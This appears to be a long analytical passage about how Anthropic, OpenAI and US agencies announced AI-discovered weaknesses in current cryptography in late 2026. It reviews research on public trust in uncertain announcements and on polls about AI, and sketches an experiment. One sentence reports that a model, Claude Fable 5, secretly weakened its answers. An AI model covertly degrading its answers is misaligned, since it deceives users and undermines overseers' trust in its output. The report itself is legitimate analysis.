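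Much less is public about the second finding, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not named an affected system. A "weakness" could be a method that cuts the expected time for an attack from a billion years to 100 million, or one that cuts it to an afternoon. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had revealed whether the discovery merely weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the systems completely.

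### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which finding it concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 November | Anthropic shared draft results with several cryptographers | Lattices |
| Late November | Staff hints and online rumours suggested that AI had broken RSA-2048 | Neither, as far as anyone has confirmed |
| 30 November | Anthropic published its papers and CIRG its assessment | Lattices |
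| 1 December | Commentators declared the scare empty | Lattices |
| 2 December | The NSA issued an urgent notice, three agencies issued a calmer statement, and eight technology companies called for faster upgrades | Cryptography in use now |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement | Cryptography in use now |

### Rumours, then a real but theoretical result

RSA-2048 is RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys, a common size on the internet. Anyone who could break it cheaply could impersonate websites and read a lot of private traffic. According to Caputo and colleagues, people also speculated that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the 55-year-old question of whether every problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If it can, and someone found a practical way to do so, most encryption would fail.

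The rumours were easier to believe because AI had recently settled other famous questions. According to a footnote in CIRG's assessment, OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard some problems must be. By that autumn, a cryptographer who dismissed rumours only because they sounded absurd would often have been wrong.

An outsider gave a fairly reassuring answer that Anthropic could have given first. On 30 November, Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, announced that he had obtained the result, that it was "very significant" and that it did not concern RSA. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reported this when Anthropic had not yet published or commented on the papers. That same day, three people told Reuters that the company was planning an announcement about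 post-quantum encryption.

Anthropic handled the publication itself much better. CIRG members had received the drafts two weeks earlier, so their assessment was ready on the same day as the papers, and outsiders could read the papers and dispute it. The members explained what the attack could not do, warned that it was likely to improve, and recommended that NIST standardise alternatives based on other kinds of mathematics. They also advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

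Many experts nevertheless thought the fuss was excessive. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) described a backlash among security specialists, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were years away and that RSA was unaffected. Commentators had examined the lattice papers and found no practical attack, so they could reasonably conclude, on the evidence available on 1 December, that the scare was unfounded.

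They may have been wrong to assume that the papers were everything Anthropic had. A paper on lattices that does not affect RSA is no evidence of whether the company has another, unpublished result. Kobeissi's denial was limited in the same way, because he described only the document he had seen.

Unlike the commentators, Anthropic knew about both findings, or at least must have known by the next day, when the government referred to them. It reassured readers that the lattice results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". This was true of the lattice results, but readers worried about today's systems would naturally have taken it as an answer to their worry, and Anthropic did not warn them that it wasn't one. It may have felt unable to because it was consulting officials about what to disclose.

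### Two government texts on 2 December

On 2 December the NSA published a notice and a joint statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both referred to discoveries by "SI" companies. SI stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

The wording of the notice below comes from passages in Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, and in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The wording of the joint statement comes from the NSA's website.

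| | NSA notice | Three-agency statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and the general public |
| Description of the danger | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| What it asked for | "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography | Industry and government should "expeditiously upgrade" |
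| Reason for haste | Adversaries are already storing encrypted data, and some hardware is difficult to update | AI is improving quickly |

Both descriptions of the danger can be true. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and the three agencies denied only that this one was both immediate and widespread. It could still be immediate for a few targets, or threaten everyone some years from now. When the NSA called the danger significant, it was also counting the older worry about quantum computers along with the new discoveries.

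The difference in audience explains most of the difference in tone. If a foreign intelligence service records an embassy's encrypted messages today and learns to read them in 2032, it may find references to agents who are still alive. A shopper whose card expires in 2029 has little to fear from someone decrypting a payment that late. National security buyers also faced a deadline unrelated to the discoveries. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that their new purchases had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January.

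Ordinary readers still had good reasons to see a conflict. The NSA had signed both texts on the same day, about the same discoveries. It addressed its notice to national security systems but added that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depends on cryptography, which sounds like a warning to everybody. The calmer text opened with several paragraphs on American leadership and the power of the new models, and only then gave the reassurance that frightened people needed.

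The press could not reconcile the two texts within a day. Reuters was unable to do so immediately, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The Korea Herald ran the Reuters story under a headline about the stronger wording, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Otto quoted the "significant threat" sentence straight after the joint statement and attributed it only to "the release", so a reader could easily think that one document contained both. By the next morning, reporters were covering the confusion itself, as in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

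Neither the notice's opening nor the reassuring passage in the joint statement mentioned Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. Otto wrote that the NSA's push followed those papers, and Slashdot linked the NSA's phrase "recent discoveries" to its own story about them. If the papers did prompt the push, the advice looked very odd, because the NSA was telling people to hurry towards the standards the papers had cast doubt on.

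A Slashdot reader called pla noticed this and concluded that an AI company had probably found "something much, much bigger". Matishak and Martin were more cautious, but they saw that the NSA had written "companies" in the plural and had left the lattice standards unchanged. Both readings were broadly right. Officials could have spared readers the guesswork by adding one sentence: "These discoveries are separate from the lattice results that Anthropic published on Monday."

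### Eight companies, and the guessing that followed

Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance in a two-sentence statement. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) gives the text. The companies urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible" and promised to help. They did not describe the danger or explain why they were all speaking at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention that their own discoveries had prompted the guidance.

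Agreement among eight large competitors usually suggests that something is important, but without an explanation, it mostly made people more worried. The announcement left many observers wondering whether the danger had already arrived, according to *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Some well-informed people tried to supply the missing information. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, confirmed that the company had received a briefing. He called the matter "a big deal" and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, worked from the published guidance instead and concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, but that RSA might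 do as a stopgap. Tsai quoted both men on the same page, which would have given a reader responsible for an RSA system two different impressions of how worried to be.

Valsorda's inference was clever but uncertain. The NSA had told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and had suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure. But Matishak and Martin noted that none of the listed methods is approved for national security systems, and that the NSA did not describe them as broken or weakened. The NSA could therefore have based the list on existing rules as easily as on a new discovery.

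British officials gave the clearest outside confirmation. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and "valid" but posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre also told the newspaper the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not those in the lattice papers. These British statements, public by 3 December, gave details that the US government had not spelled out.

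Whitehouse has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate an American company's discovery. However, he did not say whether his own cryptographers had tested the result or relied on the NSA's account. If they relied on the NSA, his agreement is much weaker evidence than a separate check would be.

### Bitcoin, security firms and Anthropic's shares

Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so they had a direct interest in which systems were weak. The price closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day before the government's warnings. By 5 December, shortly before the joint statement, it had fallen around 27%, to about $43,300. It rose to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the statement but was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon. These figures come from The Rupture Brief, a small site that credited Bitcoin Magazine for the 5 December movements.

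Some owners took precautions. On 3 December, four wallets inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address, CoinDesk reported in a passage that Tsai reproduced. Cybersecurity shares rose during the same few days. Investors who sold bitcoin and bought these shares were probably reacting to the encryption news, since a general loss of confidence would have lowered the price of both.

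The recovery on 5 December was brief, which suggests that the joint statement did not settle the question Bitcoin's owners cared about. The companies denied an immediate threat but did not mention elliptic curves. A trader who had sold because of Valsorda's analysis would have found nothing in the statement to contradict it.

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening of the market on 30 November, but the encryption papers cannot have caused the rise. Anthropic had still not published them at 4:53 that afternoon, New York time, when Constantin's article about Kobeissi appeared. Investors may have been reacting to rumours about the papers, but Amodei's essay also reached them that morning. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, when large movements are common, so nobody can assign the rise to one cause.

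### The joint statement, sentence by sentence

The joint statement, 15 sentences in five paragraphs, came out around midday in Washington on Saturday 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI began with the most important fact, that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. This confirmed who had made the discovery and that it concerned current systems. The companies wrote only "in recent months" and "some", without giving the date or naming the systems. They also did not say whether they had found the same weakness or two different ones.

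In their second sentence, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". That ruled out a programming error, so engineers will have to replace the whole method because no ordinary patch will help. Many readers may have found it soothing that the problem was old, but if the weaknesses have always existed, anybody could have found them earlier. The companies gave no view on whether anyone had.

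In the third sentence, the companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public". Again, they did not say how many months "immediate" covered. They also mentioned only the public, while the NSA had been more worried about secrets that governments need to keep for decades.

In the next paragraph, the companies wrote that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the government and had consulted officials closely on disclosure. They did not explain who would make the final decision if they disagreed. They then confirmed that the government's announcement of 2 December had referred to these discoveries, which ended three days of guessing about the source of the warning. That sentence linked to the NSA's urgent notice, while the next one, on the need to upgrade, linked to the calmer statement by the three agencies. In effect,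 the companies endorsed both texts without helping readers reconcile them.

The following sentence also justified upgrading by explaining that the new standards use different mathematics, which does not share the weaknesses. The companies did not say that the discoveries were "unrelated" to Anthropic's lattice papers until the seventh sentence, although this was the fact journalists had most needed on 2 December. They still did not mention that the lattice papers had slightly lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in two of the standards it was now urging everyone to adopt. CIRG had explained why adopting them was still the right decision, and a link to its assessment would have been enough.

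In the fourth paragraph, the companies observed that AI was advancing quickly and that American laboratories were not the only ones developing it. They implied that somebody else might find the same weaknesses, but gave no estimate. They said everyone could deal with the problem by following the NSA's steps. That is harder than it sounds for a small business, because the NSA had written its guidance mainly for government systems and their contractors.

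The tenth sentence was the statement's most informative. Anthropic and OpenAI had moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and would finish critical systems sooner. For comparison, Otto gave 2029 as Google's target and 2030 as the federal deadline. The date shows roughly how much time the companies think they can safely take, without revealing anything about the attack. The commitment is also fairly credible, because changing encryption across a large company takes a lot of engineering work and outsiders can partly check whether it has been done. Anyone who connects to a public website can see which kind of encryption it offers.

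The final paragraph defended the research. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release so that defenders have time to act. They called this best practice because "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

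This argument fits the lattice papers better than the secret finding. Cryptographers come to trust a system because they can read about failed attacks on it and try to do better. CIRG had asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into attacking each one. The companies could have answered part of that request without describing a successful attack, for instance by listing widely used systems that their models had failed to weaken. However, such a list would have helped readers work out which systems were missing from it, so being more open carried a real risk.

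In the last two sentences, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that neither their commercial nor their internal models would help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention exceptions for academic cryptographers, who need to develop attacks to test whether a system is safe.

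### What reporters added over the next three days

On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies and the administration had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked them to pause this work and that the NSA had issued its warning sooner than even the companies anticipated.

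If VandeHei's unnamed sources are right, "no immediate threat" would depend partly on nobody with enough computers attempting an attack, a condition the joint statement left out. Johnson, writing the same day, read the companies' text as strongly suggesting that they were not close to completely breaking any modern system. The omission would matter because that was a fair reading of what the companies had published.

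The reported request for a pause would also explain why the companies had quoted Goldwasser. On 5 December, most readers probably did not know that anyone in government wanted to slow this research. The NSA responded three days later that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause in cryptographic work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). It could have asked three companies to stop one line of research without slowing AI as a whole.

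On 7 December, the New York Times reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* that, according to the Times, Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and OpenAI had managed to "replicate" the discovery in November.

That word is hard to reconcile with "separately found". If OpenAI knew that Anthropic had succeeded, it had a reason to look for the weakness and to keep looking. OpenAI's success would still be good evidence that the weakness is real, and even better evidence if it never saw Anthropic's method. But it would be weaker evidence that a third laboratory will soon find the weakness without a hint, and the companies' case for urgency depends on how likely that is.

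### What the coordination achieved

Caputo and colleagues described the statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid repeating a "chaotic rollout". The statements helped somewhat, because the companies, the White House and the Director of National Intelligence published compatible messages on the same day, and reporters could finally attribute the warning to its source. Johnson clearly separated the two findings the next morning, though he still called the disclosure process "messy and confusing". Tangermann found the joint statement hard to follow.

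The plainest reassurance came from an unnamed US official, who told Axios that nobody was draining bank accounts and that "people don't need to hoard food". It would have been better if the public statement of 2 December had included an equally clear, preferably less dramatic, sentence from a named official whom people could later hold to account.

The first attempt failed even though officials and developers had coordinated. The three agencies wrote on 2 December that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", and eight companies had a joint text ready that night. The two sides had therefore agreed on the substance, but had not made sure that a reader could put their separate texts together. If VandeHei is right about the timing, they had months to prepare before the NSA moved earlier than its partners expected. The companies that sold processors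 with the Spectre flaw had similar trouble when their embargo ended six days early.

Two sentences would have prevented much of the confusion on 2 December without helping an attacker: one distinguishing the new discoveries from the lattice papers, and one explaining why national security systems had to move faster than other systems. Anthropic had even less reason to leave Kobeissi to address the RSA rumour, at least as far as the lattice papers were concerned. A general denial would have been riskier, because if Anthropic denied every false rumour about its secret work, people could infer that a rumour was true when the company stayed silent.

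Naming the affected system is a harder case. An attacker who knows the name knows where to look, so the companies could reasonably want to withhold it to give defenders a head start. The secret seems to have lasted about five days. Valsorda had published a good guess by 3 December, and the New York Times named elliptic curves on 7 December. During those days, skilled attackers could read Valsorda's guess as easily as anyone, while an ordinary company with a limited budget didn't know which of its systems to replace first.

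Even if the newspaper is right about the name, outsiders cannot check how much computing power an attack would need, whether the two companies found the same weakness, how promptly they reported it or how many people can see the details. The first of these matters most, because every public assurance that there is no immediate threat depends on it. Anyone with the training can repeat CIRG's reasoning about the lattice papers, but for the weakness in current systems the public has only the word of the two companies that found it, the government they consulted and a British agency that the NSA briefed. CIRG's members had already kept Anthropic's drafts largely out of public view for two weeks and then published a frank assessment. Neither company has announced that it asked them, or any other outside cryptographers, to examine the second finding.

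## What experiments and surveys show about trust in such announcements

Almost everyone whose reaction to these announcements is on record is a journalist, researcher, investor or official. Bitcoin owners could show their reaction by selling, but there is no record of how banking app users who have never heard of elliptic curves reacted. Psychologists have run good experiments on how ordinary people respond to uncertain or unwelcome news, and pollsters have asked Americans about AI companies many times. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people respond when an AI developer restricts a release, so the closest evidence concerns unemployment figures, vaccines and companies in trouble.

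### Admitting uncertainty

A company may bury its doubts, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because it fears that admitting them will make it look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether that fear is justified. Four were online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and the fifth involved 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

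In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated, on scales up to seven, how much they trusted the number and the people who had written the report.

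| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and a caveat in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The gaps between the top two rows could be due to chance, but the verbal caveat clearly lowered trust. Across all four online experiments, it reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers) and trust in the source by 0.21. A range reduced trust in the number by only 0.15 and made almost no difference to trust in the source.

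Adding the word "estimated" had no effect because readers didn't notice it. In the experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less, but they reacted to a range the same way as everyone else. On the BBC website, readers who saw unemployment given as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw 3.9% alone.

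*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. This large replication is reassuring, but three of its authors also worked on the original study, so a replication by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

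People can also react in opposite ways, which an average doesn't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

I would be cautious about applying any of this to AI companies, which start from a much worse position than official statisticians. 

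 The BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at more than five out of seven before anyone could have called them hype merchants.

 The ratings came from people who had chosen to answer a survey about the article, too, and they may have been friendlier than most.

The results suggest that a company could state some of its doubts as ranges. Anthropic could have given a range for the "thousands" of flaws that Mythos Preview had found, since contractors had checked a sample. In 2019, OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous at all, which is hard to express as a range. A prominent caveat in words would probably have lowered readers' trust in the warning, which would have been right because OpenAI itself wasn't sure of it.

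### Telling people the drawbacks

Openness can also make people less likely to respond as the speaker wants. In July 2021, Petersen and colleagues published *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, based on experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read clear information that was either favourable or unfavourable.

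Clear information about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An authority that expects to need the public's cooperation again may therefore do better to admit a drawback, even if fewer people follow its advice this time.

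*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and most of those blamed messages they could not understand. But people often misjudge why they hold an opinion, and someone who already distrusts vaccines has a reason to blame the scientists and politicians.

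The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to admit how its restriction disadvantages other people and how it might fail. Anthropic could have said in April that most hospitals and water companies would have to wait for Mythos Preview while large technology companies used it. Some readers would have liked the plan less. It is uncertain whether they would have trusted Anthropic more, because Anthropic, unlike a health authority describing a vaccine, sells the product.

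### Breaking one's own bad news

Public relations researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before somebody else does. They usually find that this helps, but the conditions matter a lot for AI companies.

*An experimental study into the effects of self disclosure* compared consumers who heard of a negative incident from the brand with those who heard of it from a third party. Overall, self-disclosure improved attitudes, trust and willingness to buy. It helped when the brand had behaved immorally but not when the problem was a harmful product.

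If that result carries over, OpenAI lost little when the Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the problem was a faulty product. Anthropic had more to lose in June, when another developer drew attention to Claude Fable 5 secretly weakening answers, because that complaint was about the company's conduct. Anthropic had technically disclosed the practice first, on one page of a 319-page document, but few people read it, so it can't have done much for trust.

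In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), self-disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. This is a serious problem for AI developers because critics have accused them since 2019 of using warnings as advertising, so many readers will suspect that an announcement is meant to persuade them.

These crisis experiments also differ from most release restrictions because the company in them makes an embarrassing admission that something has already gone wrong. A developer that holds back a model because it is too capable admits to something closer to a success, so readers have less reason to see the admission as honest.

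### Sources that disagree

Michael Smithson's *Conflict Aversion* (1999) is relevant to announcements that contradict each other. Suppose two witnesses saw a car leave an accident. In one case, one says it was blue and the other says green, while in the second case both say it was either blue or green. A listener learns about as much in both cases, but Smithson found that people prefer agreement on a vague answer to disagreement between precise ones, and find the disagreeing sources less credible.

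Professionals show some of the same preference. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, Cabantous and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price cover against several hazards. For floods and hurricanes, but not fires, the insurers wanted higher premiums when experts gave conflicting estimates than when experts agreed on a range.

This supports the case for coordination, since the clashing notices of 2 December probably made the agencies and companies somewhat less credible. But it also shows that coordination can mislead, because two companies can become more credible by agreeing on something vague without telling listeners anything more. When Anthropic and OpenAI jointly reported weaknesses in "some" cryptography, their agreement may have reassured people more than the information they gave justified.

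The comparison is limited because Smithson's sources contradicted each other about one fact, whereas the notices of 2 December differed mainly in emphasis and audience. Readers might forgive those differences if someone explained them.

### What Americans think about the pace of AI

Most recent polls on AI cover only the United States. They consistently find that people want developers to be more careful, though the share who say so depends on the alternative the pollster offers.

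*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll of registered voters. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about an outright pause. Anthropic (2026) published a survey YouGov had conducted the previous winter. Two polls are from late September 2026, one by AP-NORC, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and one by Quinnipiac University Poll, reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

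| Poll | Sample | What people had to choose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 chose careful development |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds supported it |
| Anthropic | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, November to December 2025 | Their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity | 27% included slowing development for safety |
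| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% said too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | US adults, September 2026 | One of four options for AI companies | 30% wanted them to stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated, 47% to slow down |

The low figure in Anthropic's survey is consistent with the others, because a person can want slower development and still rank three other things above it. In that survey, 47% put legal liability for harm in their top three. Such a ranking may be more informative than a yes-or-no answer for a company deciding whether to announce a delay.

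### Trust in the companies

In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic paid for the survey, but the result is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company's own industry.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

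Young Americans trust Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, no more than his rivals, although Anthropic is well known for holding back a model. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust him to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% each for Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. CNBC and Generation Lab released the survey in August, four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The survey doesn't show whether the restriction won trust, because there is no comparable figure from before April, and many respondents may have known little about Amodei.

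### Who should decide

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June, just after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Offered a choice, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards, and 24% wanted companies to. Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so they may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

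In the same survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on which of eight versions of the question people were asked. Support was highest when they had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, an option very few people want.

Later that month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found even higher support, with 89% of 1,690 adults favouring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. But Verasight reported only four answers to that question, all for or against, whereas the AI Policy Institute also let people say they weren't sure. Verasight did allow "not sure" when it asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure.

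People sometimes side with a company against the government. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults, taken in February during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology. Most respondents would let companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and only 29% said companies must give the military full access. The two polls are compatible, because a person may want a company to be free to refuse a dangerous use without wanting it to make the final decision on whether its own product is safe.

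### Almost nothing on the announcements themselves

Verasight came closest to polling people about a real release decision. In June, while Claude Fable 5 was unavailable because of the US government's order, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine "whether the model is safe". The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

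That 56% is probably the most important number in the survey. The dispute had been in the news for about a week and had cut off paying customers, yet most adults didn't feel able to judge it. Announcements of less disruptive decisions, such as a delay in pretraining, may have reached even fewer people.

There seem to be no published polls or experiments about Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview, the autumn delays or the encryption warnings. The AI Policy Institute described the Mythos restriction in its introduction but reported no question about it. AP-NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its figures could serve as a baseline for a later poll, but they are very weak evidence of how people reacted.

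### Support for a delay is not trust

If 77% of Americans want AI companies to stop or slow down, most of them would presumably welcome a delay. They could still think the company announcing it is reckless, so a company could easily misread these polls as approval.

In Quinnipiac's poll of Americans, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down AI development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. These shares add up to 151%, so at least 51% of respondents must both want AI to stop or slow down and distrust the people who would announce it.

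Distrust may even explain the support, since someone who completely trusted a developer would have less reason to want it to wait. Jackson drew the same distinction when he praised OpenAI for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but objected to a private company making the decision.

A useful poll about a particular delay would measure separately whether people think the company made the right decision, whether they believe its stated reason, and whether they would trust it to make the next decision alone. If the poll covered only the first question, people who think the company is dangerous could still approve of the delay, and the results would make the company look good.

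### When more trust would be a mistake

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than simply trust more.

In the illustrative opening example, a company's announcement alone justified only 60% confidence that the danger was real. Suppose the press office raised listeners' confidence to 90% without new evidence. The danger would still be absent in 40 of every 100 such cases, but listeners would expect it to be absent in only 10. Some would spend money on precautions they didn't need, and many would be slower to believe the next warning.

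Too little trust also does harm. If a hospital ignores a sound warning about encryption because it came from an AI company, patients' records stay exposed. The 15% in Anthropic's survey is not obviously too low or too high, because people were judging companies in general. Trust in a given announcement is appropriate when it depends on how good the evidence is.

### An experiment on joint and separate announcements

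Researchers could test whether coordination helps people make that distinction. They could invent two AI companies and a government agency, so that participants' opinions of real ones don't interfere, and have them warn of a software fault in hospital pumps. Each participant would read the warning in one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What participants read |
| --- | --- |
| Separate and clashing | Three accurate texts, some stressing urgency and others calm |
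| Separate and compatible | Three texts with the same emphasis, each written alone |
| Joint | One text that all three sign and say they wrote together |
| Joint with a reviewer | The joint text and a short report by outside engineers who examined the evidence |

Researchers need to include separate but compatible statements in the comparison. If they compared a joint statement only with conflicting ones, they couldn't tell whether people liked the coordination or just the lack of contradiction.

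In each arrangement, half the participants would read a well-supported warning, in which the companies used different methods to find the fault and tested randomly chosen pumps. The other half would read an inflated warning, in which the second company only repeated the first company's test, on pumps chosen because they already looked faulty. All the texts would state these facts equally clearly, so a careful reader could notice the difference. The outside engineers would confirm the well-supported warning and say that the evidence did not support the inflated one.

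Participants would then estimate the chance that the danger was real and rate their trust in each company and the agency. They would also answer questions about which pumps had the fault and what hospitals should do. Two weeks later, the researchers would tell them whether the warning had proved correct and ask them to rate their trust again.

The main outcome would be the gap between belief in the sound warning and belief in the inflated one. These invented results show why average belief would be misleading:

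| Arrangement | Belief in the sound warning | Belief in the inflated warning | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate and compatible | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Joint | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The results would count against coordination if the extra signatures on the joint statement made both warnings more believable but mostly helped the one that didn't deserve belief. They would also count against it if readers of the joint statement did no better on the factual questions than readers of the compatible statements, because clarity is supposed to be the main benefit of coordination. The researchers should publish both criteria before collecting any data.

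The experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of the eight groups, or 11,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap of 0.15 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold. That is close to the size of Kerr and colleagues' study. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, an experiment on self-disclosure and reputation, divided 273 Dutch participants among eight groups of about 34, which is enough to detect only fairly large differences.

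Most people would hear of a real warning through the news, so the researchers should also have working journalists write articles from each set of texts on a two-hour deadline. A second sample of the public would read only their headlines and articles. If the joint text produced more accurate articles, it could help people who never saw the statement.

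## Ways to coordinate what is said, and their limits

Developers will keep making joint announcements whether or not anyone runs such an experiment. By December 2026 they could build on an accord with the White House, an industry body that passes warnings between companies, evaluators who work inside a company, and expert groups that examine a finding before it is made public. These arrangements mostly help people who already know a good deal share information, and do much less to help a developer explain a restriction to everyone else.

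### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

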